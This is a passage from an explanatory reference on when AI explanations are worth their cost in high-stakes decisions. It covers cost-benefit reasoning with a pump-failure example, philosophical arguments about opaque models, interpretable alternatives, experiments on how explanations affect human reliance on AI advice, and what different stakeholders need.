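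| Large pump, misleading explanation (r = 15%) | $10,000 | $14,250 | $500 | −$4,750 |
| Large pump, more accurate model (p = 1%) | $2,000 | $1,980 | $500 | −$480 |

The first two rows support the common argument. The explanation costs $500 for either pump, so it is well worth having for the large one and a waste of money for the small one. If M is always a tenth of L, the explanation becomes worth its cost when L reaches about $62,000.

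The third row shows how the argument can fail. This explanation exposes just as many errors, but it makes the supervisor reject good advice 15% of the time, perhaps because it highlights readings that look irrelevant. It loses about $540 on the small pump and $4,750 on the large one. So higher stakes make a good explanation more valuable and a misleading one more harmful. Good advice outnumbers bad by 19 to 1 in this example, so rejecting even a modest share of it matters a lot. On the large pump, the explanation only breaks even when r is 10%.

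The formula can also be used to compare explanations of different depths. Suppose a deeper explanation for the large pump costs $2,000 and raises q to 25%, but also raises r to 4% because it gives the supervisor more to doubt. It is worth $6,700, which is better than no explanation but worse than the shallower one.

These figures omit some effects. A persuasive explanation might lead the supervisor to accept bad advice she would otherwise have rejected, making q effectively negative. But an explanation that reveals a fault in the model could prevent every later error of the same kind, and the formula counts only one decision.

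In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues apply similar reasoning to public policy, arguing that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their total costs. Since the benefits generally grow with the harm an algorithm could do, a self-driving car justifies more expensive explanations than a shopping recommender. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) supports this argument for low-stakes systems with studies of media recommenders and search autocompletion, in which people rarely wanted explanations in daily use and the effort of reading them could outweigh the benefit.

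Beaudouin and colleagues list seven costs of providing explanations. Organisations have to design the explanations and store records of decisions. They may lose accuracy, reveal trade secrets, weaken security, or bring products to market more slowly. An explanation also sets a precedent, which makes it harder to decide a later case differently.

Several of these drawbacks can grow with the stakes, unlike the fixed $500 cost in the formula. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of global GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of them. The need for explainability is reportedly one reason banks haven't adopted AI systems that would detect more, and publishing how such a system works would help criminals evade it. Explanation can also conflict with privacy. If an airport's face-recognition gate keeps no record of why it rejected a traveller, her personal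 data is better protected but she gets no explanation.

Lost accuracy could matter most. If making the large pump's model explainable raised its error rate from 5% to 6%, the $7,600 gain would become a $380 loss.

### The case for proven reliability

In the last row of the table, the explanation is no longer worthwhile because the model makes fewer errors, even though each error does as much harm as before. Some philosophers go further and argue that if tests have shown a system to be reliable, people can use it without explanations even when the stakes are very high.

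*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises Alex John London's 2019 argument about explanation in medicine. Doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, because nobody understands the disease or the drug well enough, so London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

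Medical history also shows that a plausible explanation can be worse than none. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

But the comparison with aspirin has a weakness, because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a model's inputs can change when a hospital buys a new scanner. A model like the one that read the word "portable" could do well in tests at one hospital and badly at the next. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote therefore treats opacity in medical models as a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that the models work in new settings, or harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together.

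In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the theory that people can justifiably believe a system's result if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, hospital staff can believe that a chemotherapy dose is right without being able to follow how the system calculated it. The evidence for reliability comes from comparing outputs with known answers and experimental data, checking that results don't depend on quirks of the model, examining the record of past successes and failures, and consulting experts, so a good test score alone isn't enough.

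They also argue that post hoc explanation merely moves the problem, because if a second algorithm explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This seems too pessimistic, since engineers can test explanations by changing the inputs. But they are right that somebody has to check the explanation too.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) treats interpretability as a means to other ends and argues that there are other ways to achieve them. According to Buijsman's summary, she thinks reliability can justify believing an output. To prevent discrimination, developers can compare outcomes for different groups and correct any bias they find without understanding how the model works.

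Durán and Jongsma offer only a limited defence of opaque systems. They hold that reliability can justify believing a result but is "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first, but they disagree about which risk to take, so neither more accuracy nor an explanation of the algorithm would fully settle the matter. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also emphasise this gap between belief and action. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

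### From an accurate model to a good decision

Buijsman replies to the reliability argument that even if only outcomes matter, a model's accuracy doesn't determine them, because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and people ignore good advice and follow bad advice. In one experiment he cites, people helped by a system that was right 86% of the time did no better than people who worked alone.

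Outcomes also depend on whether people can correct mistakes over time. Someone who contests a decision may accept the facts but object to the reasoning, which she can do only if she knows what the reasoning was. Developers need to know why an error occurred to prevent the next one. Buijsman mentions Tesla's self-driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. The moon's shape and colour made the cause easy to guess, but the causes of most errors are harder to identify.

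This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. As Buijsman acknowledges, developers have few ways to change a neural network other than retraining it, so they may understand a fault and still be unable to fix it precisely. He also acknowledges that in most experiments, showing people feature attributions or counterfactuals has done little to improve their decisions. This is evidence against Krishnan's suggestion that people can reconcile their judgement with a model's if they know which features it used. Buijsman concludes that current methods don't give people real understanding, which would probably help. That may be true, but then much of his case is for explanations that developers can't yet provide.

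He concedes that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system that still produces better decisions once people are using it. Both sides could therefore settle a particular case by measuring the results people get with the system, rather than the accuracy of the model alone.

Buijsman's most useful conclusion is that someone must be able to explain the *decision*, even if nobody can explain the model. He gives three examples of how this can work:

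- A hospital system suggests possible diagnoses and tests for a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician then makes the diagnosis from the test results, which she can explain without mentioning the system.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and patients had further tests if either found something suspicious. This took less work than using two radiologists and detected more cancers.
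- A health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically. An employee assesses the rest without seeing any AI advice, so a person can explain every refusal.

The chemical plant could do the same by letting the model choose which pumps to inspect first and basing repairs on the technician's measurements.

This approach works less well when a model's error leads people not to act. If the hospital system fails to suggest a crucial test, or the model puts a failing pump at the bottom of the list, there may be no human decision to explain. Buijsman's sepsis example assumes that clinicians stay skilled enough to know which tests are missing. If they don't, the opaque model is making part of the decision.

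### Arguments that do not rest on outcomes

A system can get excellent results and still treat people badly. In 2009, Washington, D.C. began to evaluate its teachers with a complex, proprietary model, and teachers the city fired could not find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares such cases to Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is charged with.

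Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes being able to tell decision-makers about their interests and values, plan their own behaviour around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. A right to explanation protects this interest, provided explanations are necessary for that purpose and do not impose too great a burden. She applies the right to institutions that have authority over people who cannot reasonably avoid them.

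Vredenburgh's argument uses a different idea of stakes from the one in the formula. A pump failure might cost a company $1 million without affecting anyone's ability to stand up for themselves. A refused loan may change the applicant's life even if it matters little to the bank. So severity in the ordinary sense is a poor guide to when Vredenburgh's argument applies.

The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related argument about legitimacy. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, he argues that governing power must be widely known and open to challenge, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. Even if a government used such a system for the common good and got the best possible results, that would not be enough, because citizens could not check its power. In Buijsman's account, Bram Vaassen argues that explanations matter for personal autonomy because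 people need them to shape their lives according to their own goals. For example, an applicant who doesn't know why lenders refuse her cannot tell whether to pay off a debt, change jobs or give up on buying a house.

Some critics think these arguments blame opacity for other problems. Durán and Jongsma discuss a medical system that recommends whichever treatment adds the most years of life, even to patients who would rather minimise their suffering. They argue that the threat to autonomy comes from giving the patient only one option. A ranked list of treatments with their risks would let the patient choose, even if nobody could explain the ranking. In a 2025 paper that MINT Lab summarises, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

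Publishing what a system is for, how well it performs and what biases it has may also be enough for some purposes. Buijsman thinks this would let people challenge the system as a whole, but someone who was refused and wants to challenge that decision would still need to know the reasons for it. This seems right, and it suggests that the arguments from self-advocacy and autonomy are strongest for local explanations of decisions about particular people.

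### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

Rudin agrees that high stakes call for understanding, but she recommends getting it from interpretable models rather than from post hoc explanations of opaque ones. She argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model, while one that matches only 90% of the time may be wrong about the case at hand.

One of her reasons is that people often have to combine a model's output with information it doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it properly. Complicated models are also easier to misuse. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks mistyped 1% of them at random, about 73% of defendants would have at least one error in their file.

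Rudin considers it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. A program called CORELS produced a model with three rules that predicted rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

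CORELS searches for the list of rules that makes this total as small as possible:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the program includes another rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The developer can therefore decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and may find that very little has to be given up.

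Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, a problem closer to the pump case. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had been produced, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were simple.

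Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Comparing it with the three-rule model therefore shows that a secret, complicated formula can be unnecessary, but not that simple models generally match neural networks. Her argument is most convincing for data that already comes in meaningful categories, such as age or number of offences. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks developers can build some of it into image models without losing accuracy.

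Buijsman cites four other studies, from 2020 to 2022, that also found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. One may still exist in particular cases, so an organisation has to measure it for its own task. Building interpretable models takes more computing and expert time, and Rudin admits that many organisations lack the analysts to do it. She thinks the expense is worthwhile when errors are costly.

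In medicine, critics of interpretability have called a preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice", arguing that less accurate models lead to more deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a preference for accurate but opaque systems could be the lethal prejudice. Their argument, like Buijsman's, depends on the point that a more accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors use it badly.

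Rudin suggests two possible rules for regulators. The stronger would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. Expense seems to be the only good objection to the weaker rule. Under it, the pump's supplier would have to publish results for something like the two-point scorecard beside those for the neural network. If they were equally accurate, the plant could use the scorecard. If the network caught more failures, the plant would at least know how many more it would miss by using the scorecard instead.

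### What makes a decision high-stakes

"High stakes" usually refers to severity, which is L in the formula. How much explanation people can use also depends on whether they can reverse the decision, how much time they have, and whether the system can act without them. These factors don't always vary with severity or with each other.

The harder a decision is to reverse, the more important it is to have the explanation beforehand. A bank can reconsider a refused loan, so an explanation given the next day may still prevent most of the harm, but a surgeon cannot put back a healthy organ, so an explanation is worth much more before the operation than after it. A reversible error may still become permanent if nobody notices it, and an explanation can help people notice.

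Time pressure limits how detailed an explanation can be, even when a mistake would be fatal. Beaudouin and colleagues imagine a driver supervising a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. She needs to know only that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist and that she must intervene. If the car hits the cyclist, investigators will need a detailed record of how it processed the scene. The severity is the same in both cases, but the driver has no time to read such a record.

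The system's authority matters because an explanation can prevent an error only if someone has the power to intervene. Beaudouin and colleagues suggest that systems that support decisions may need different explanations from systems that make them. An expert radiologist may recognise when her software is likely to be wrong, and so need less explanation. When a system acts alone, nobody reads an explanation before it acts, so q is zero for that decision.

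For example, an automatic system might close a valve within a second of detecting a gas leak. An error could kill people, but no explanation can help during that second. The engineers need one before they install the system, when they can still find out which readings would make it fail to close the valve. A model that predicts bearing wear a month ahead may involve much less severe failures, but the plant's staff have plenty of time to examine the reasons for its prediction.

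## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation's net value depends on how often it exposes bad advice (q) and how often it makes someone reject good advice (r). The pump examples used invented values, but experimenters can measure both by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording whether they follow it. In such experiments, explanations often make people follow advice more, but seldom make them much better at telling good advice from bad.

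### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In a typical experiment, people answer a question alone, see the system's advice, and then give a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that experimenters should look only at cases where the advice could make a difference, and calculate two rates:

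- when the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, how often she switched to the advice
- when the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, how often she kept her own answer

Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. Someone who always obeys the system would score 100% and 0%, and someone who always ignores it would score 0% and 100%.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and judged whether each citation supported the answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a large improvement, but the model also led to false reliance.

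| | All cases | Physician judged that a citation supported the advice | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported the model, they were more than twice as likely to adopt correct advice, but they also gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had some reason to rely on the citations, because the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated an answer found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But because a supporting citation usually accompanied a right answer, the wrong answers that had one were harder to catch.

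All the physicians saw citations, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with the answer alone. A physician who already found an answer persuasive may also have judged its citations more generously.

### Trust, speed, understanding and correct decisions

Researchers who test explanations may measure trust, speed, understanding or correct decisions, and it is easy to mistake a gain in one for a gain in another. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found that only five measured the clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

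Trust is the easiest thing for explanations to raise. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers trusted an AI reviewer significantly more when it gave full explanations than when it gave none. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment in which 213 people saw explanations as pictures, rules or ordinary language. All three formats raised trust, with no significant difference between them. But ratings of how understandable and predictable the system seemed did not show the same rise, so people can apparently trust a system more without feeling that they understand it better.

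Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. If the pump model has learned something false, a supervisor who trusts it more because it gives reasons is worse off. Questionnaires can reveal unwarranted trust only if researchers also compare the answers with the system's performance. Yet questionnaires are the usual way to measure trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, counts 60 studies that used them and 30 that relied on methods such as interviews and observation.

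People's ratings of their own understanding are also a poor guide to what they know, because people tend to think they understand things better than they do (the illusion of explanatory depth). *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of how well they understood charts of a model's behaviour. The ratings rose in all seven scenarios, most of all in one about a defective product.

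Speed matters in maintenance because a stopped machine can cost money every hour. *XAgentMaint* (2026) describes a system that predicts failures in aircraft engines and explains each prediction in ordinary language. The system draws on 1,800 maintenance records and six documents about ways an engine can fail. In a study with 22 participants, those given the explanations finished diagnostic tasks 28% faster than those given only a numerical score.

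That is a useful gain, but a score does not show what is wrong with an engine, so almost any relevant information might have saved time. An engineer who accepts a plausible but false diagnosis also finishes quickly. Three experts rated the fidelity of the explanations at 83.7%, but experts can judge whether an explanation makes engineering sense more easily than whether it matches the model. A stronger test would use machines with known faults and record both whether people find the faults and how long they take.

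Better decisions can also take longer. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. When they used the AI to check work they had already finished, explanations improved their median score for finding these events by about 30% over the same AI without explanations. Explanations took extra time, as did leaving the AI until the end, and most preferred having its help from the start.

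The result is promising because the participants were experts doing their own job. But there were only eight of them. The explanations also combined feature attributions with the AI's confidence and decision threshold, so it is unclear which part helped. Finally, answers were judged by the same standard used to train the AI, so experts who agreed with the AI would tend to look accurate.

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, studied which explanations people prefer. They showed 17 people six confusing scenes in an automated home or office, such as a speaker playing unexpectedly. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation (the speaker is on because no meeting is taking place), a counterfactual one (it would be off if there were a meeting) and no explanation. They preferred causal explanations when time was short and counterfactual ones when they wanted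 to change the system's behavior. The causal wording scored 4.24 for clarity against 2.94 for the counterfactual wording, while the counterfactual content scored slightly higher for usefulness. These results can help someone design a display, but the participants had no decisions to get right or wrong.

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 179 people to accept or reject four loan applications with the help of a model's predictions, two of which were wrong. Participants decided once without an explanation and again with a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual. Counterfactuals raised the average number of correct decisions by 0.31 out of four, while the other styles made no significant difference. Yet participants were least satisfied with counterfactuals and most satisfied with rules.

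The published figures are inconsistent. If two of four predictions are wrong, someone who agrees with all four makes two correct decisions, and someone who agrees with three makes at most three, so a person's agreements and correct decisions can't add up to more than six. In the group that improved most, the reported averages after the explanation are 3.48 agreements and 2.84 correct decisions, which add up to 6.32. When the groups were analyzed separately, this was the only one in which counterfactuals made a significant difference, so the main result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its decisions without an explanation, and reconsidering may itself improve decisions.

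### Following advice more or judging it better

An explanation can improve average accuracy without helping anyone recognise a mistake. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether asking prices were reasonable. A language model gave advice that was right 75% of the time, and half the participants also saw its written explanation.

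Explanations significantly improved people's decisions overall, but only because people followed the advice more often and most of it was correct. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. They followed the advice more when the two verdicts agreed. This would normally be sensible, but the researchers had chosen cars for which agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Showing the separate verdicts made people significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice.

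For a yes-or-no decision, the share of correct decisions is:

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R

The advice was correct in 75% of cases. Participants who saw only the overall advice followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice, so they were right 61.8% of the time. Those who saw separate verdicts and explanations followed 77.4% of the correct advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, so they were right 66.9% of the time. Both groups would have been right more often if they had always followed the advice.

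If people behaved the same way with a model that was right only 40% of the time, the fuller display would lower their accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%. Real users might notice that the model was unreliable, but the calculation shows that the same display can help or harm depending on the quality of the advice.

The difference between the two kinds of error matters even more for the pump. In the experiment, explanations made people 2.3 percentage points less likely to reject wrong advice and 4.7 points less likely to reject right advice. If q and r for the large pump were −2.3 and −4.7 points, an explanation would be worth about $2,800, because it would prevent needless stoppages. If a missed failure cost $10 million rather than $1 million, the same explanation would lose about $7,500. However, q could easily be zero, and the participants were judging car prices, so plant supervisors might respond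 differently. Still, if explanations mainly make people more compliant, they are least useful where following bad advice is far more costly than rejecting good advice.

Greater compliance is useful when people would otherwise ignore good advice. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Buijsman, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. The system brought no improvement because participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Mishra and colleagues report that, in this line of research, feature attributions made people more likely to adopt correct advice without making them less likely to reject wrong advice. That is an improvement, though it came from correcting excessive doubt.

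Explanations have a weaker record of protecting people from bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a deliberately biased model with explanations. The explanations failed to prevent the harm from the biased advice, but this result doesn't show that they caused it.

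Randomised trials since then have often tested access to a language model as a whole. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone. These trials are good evidence about working with a language model, but they can't isolate the effect of its explanations.

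Explanations sometimes expose errors. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training reading radiology reports. In some tasks the AI was wrong and so were the readers at first, but the readers corrected their answers after seeing the AI's explanation. The flawed explanation may have prompted them to think again, as advocates of explanations hope.

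Results are mixed across studies. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 13 studies tested whether explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports more favorable results, with better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 assessments.

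Two differences may explain much of this gap. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants. Some of the imaging results also seem to combine the benefits of the AI's advice and its explanation, so a doctor who improved after receiving both may have needed only the advice.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people given AI advice with explanations did better on average than people with no support, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit could be even smaller.

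These findings agree with a broader analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) replies that this pessimistic conclusion comes from paying too little attention to human learning. The reply is reasonable, since someone who uses a system for months may learn where it fails, but it needs support from longer experiments.

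### Whether deeper explanations work better

Most of these experiments compare some explanation with none, so they cannot show how deep an explanation should be. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans.

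| Output from GPT-4 | Average length | Gain in accuracy over working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short justifications | 209 words | 2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 189 words | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

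Where the last column has two figures, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The list of five was the longest output and helped least. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and so discourage doctors from considering anything else.

The researchers attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being better able to spot errors. The figures are consistent with that when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The reasoning seems instead to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, even when the reasoning was flawed. They accepted correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step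 reasoning was flawed, compared with 81.2% when a short output was flawed.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The experiment is good evidence that the form of an explanation matters, but only weak evidence that a deeper explanation helps experts catch mistakes.

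Other studies that varied the amount of explanation have found little effect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) mentions one in which people given a lot of information performed no better than people given a little. The imaging review describes another in which extra levels of explanation did not significantly change clinicians' trust. The added information may only have made the explanations longer, not deeper, so neither result shows that depth is useless.

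The kind of question an explanation answers may matter more. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, local explanations improved performance or agreement with the AI more than global ones did. This makes sense when someone has to judge a particular recommendation. But a global explanation can help someone decide whether to give the AI a task in the first place. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who learned the overall logic of an AI's predictions became better at judging their own ability, and delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when they discovered that the AI's logic differed from their own.

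Deeper explanations also take more effort to use. If the pump's supervisor received a score for each of the 2,880 readings, she would have to find the few that mattered while the alarm was sounding. She might give up and simply trust the model, or ignore it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* notes that confusing or mentally demanding explanations can reduce clinicians' trust or leave it unchanged. But Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on experts using AI advice and concluded that there is too little research to establish how the advice affects mental load.

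### From online volunteers to experts

Many experiments recruit people online because experts are expensive and busy. The participants who judged car prices received £2.50 for a session that typically took 17 minutes, and they lost no money if they judged badly. A supervisor at a chemical plant knows the pumps, may have to justify her decision to a manager, and could be standing near a pump if it breaks apart. She might examine an explanation more carefully than the participants did, or have less time to examine it.

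Expertise seems to help people resist wrong advice. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues gave lay people and primary care physicians explanations of AI advice about skin conditions. The explanations made lay people more inclined to accept the AI's answers uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. But wrong advice can still mislead experts. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% when the AI was right and fell by 7% when it was wrong.

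Experts may also stop paying attention to a system that is usually right. In Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Buijsman recounts that recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. More experienced recruiters did better with the less accurate AI but worse with the more accurate one.

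Chae and colleagues found something similar in a loan experiment that varied only the model's stated accuracy. Before seeing any explanation, people told that the model was 96% accurate made fewer correct decisions than people told that the same model was 63% accurate. If believing that a model is accurate makes people less attentive, they may not read an explanation even when it contains the clue to a rare error.

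Even studies of professionals rarely involve real consequences. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers had made up the AI's advice. Safety is one reason. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) used simulated drives to examine how people react when a self-driving car explains itself wrongly, because real drives could have endangered the participants. People may act differently when they could be hurt than they say they would in a simulation.

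A plant could reduce this uncertainty by testing its own supervisors on past cases with known results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust. The test would need to include many of the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, a random sample of 100 cases will contain only about five mistakes, too few to show whether an explanation helps anyone catch them. But if the model is wrong in half the test cases, the supervisors may become much more suspicious than they would be at work.

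## What each group of stakeholders needs

Most experiments on AI advice study only people deciding whether to follow a recommendation. Other people need explanations for different reasons. An official who approves the pump's model may never hear an alarm, and an investigator may arrive only after a pump has broken apart.

### Who needs an explanation, why and when

McDermid and colleagues sort the people outside a development team who may need an explanation into eight classes:

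- Prediction-recipients, such as mortgage applicants and hospital patients, feel the effects of a prediction but don't operate the system.
- End users, such as car drivers, operate the system and also feel its effects.
- Expert users, such as clinicians and remote pilots, operate the system without feeling its effects directly, but may have to answer for what they do with its advice.
- Regulators approve systems and oversee their continued use.
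- Service providers put a system forward for approval and vouch for it afterwards.
- Accident investigators analyse what went wrong and recommend ways to avoid a repeat.
- Lawyers and courts work out who is liable for harm.
- Insurers carry the financial risk, and may set stricter standards than the regulator does.

Prediction-recipients are the people earlier sections call affected persons. "End user" has a narrower meaning here than its usual one, which covers everyone who works with a system's output. The broader meaning is more convenient because an airline pilot belongs to both of the narrower classes, as an expert who is also on board the plane.

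McDermid and colleagues list six purposes of explanation. Everyone needs clarity about the model or its outputs. The other five purposes, which depend on that clarity, are compliance with law and good practice, confidence in an output before acting on it, consent and control (such as taking over from a self-driving car in time), challenge to an output, and continual improvement of the system. An explanation can come before, with or after an output. The researchers drew these categories from their own work with developers, companies and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to check them.

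The table below adds the five levels of depth to the scheme by McDermid and colleagues. Most of the purposes and times come from their work, but the levels are judgements that no experiment has tested.

| Stakeholder | Main purposes | When | Levels of depth (this reference's own assignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert end user, such as a driver | Control, challenge | Before and during use | Before: 2, and from 4 the conditions in which the system fails. During: 1 |
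| Expert end user, such as a clinician or shift supervisor | Confidence, control, challenge | Before and during use | Before: 2 to 4 for the whole model. During: 1 and 3, and 4 if there is time |
| Affected person, such as a loan applicant | Challenge | With the decision and after it | 1, 3 and 4, and 5 if she contests the decision |
| Regulator | Confidence, compliance | Before approval | 2 to 5 for the whole model |
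| Service provider | Confidence, compliance, improvement | Before release and after faults | All five |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After an accident | All five, for both the output and the whole model |
| Lawyers and courts | Compliance, challenge | After harm or a complaint | All five, especially 5 |
| Insurer | Confidence, compliance | Before cover starts and after a claim | 2, 4 and 5 |

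The regulator's row has no explanation of individual outputs, because a regulator approves a model before it goes into service. McDermid and colleagues show why a regulator would need more than accuracy figures. They trained two neural networks to predict whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. One was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%, so a regulator comparing test results would have little reason to prefer either.

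DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, revealed a large difference between the two networks. The first gave almost no importance to age, gender or ethnicity, and relied more on things a clinician would normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second gave more importance to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn that ignoring gender doesn't make a model fair, and can make it less fair. But the regulator can use the attribution to decide what to ask the supplier. Age may be medically relevant, or it may stand in for past differences in treatment, and the supplier would need a level 5 answer to show which.

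McDermid and colleagues doubt that an explanation at the moment of decision would help drivers much in practice. They suggest that a more powerful opaque model might be justified in a car if investigators could still explain its behaviour after an incident. The driver's row therefore puts most of the depth before the journey. The supervisor at the chemical plant, however, often has minutes or hours to decide. DeepLIFT took one or two minutes on a modest computer, which would be fast enough for a worn bearing but far too slow for a cyclist in the road.

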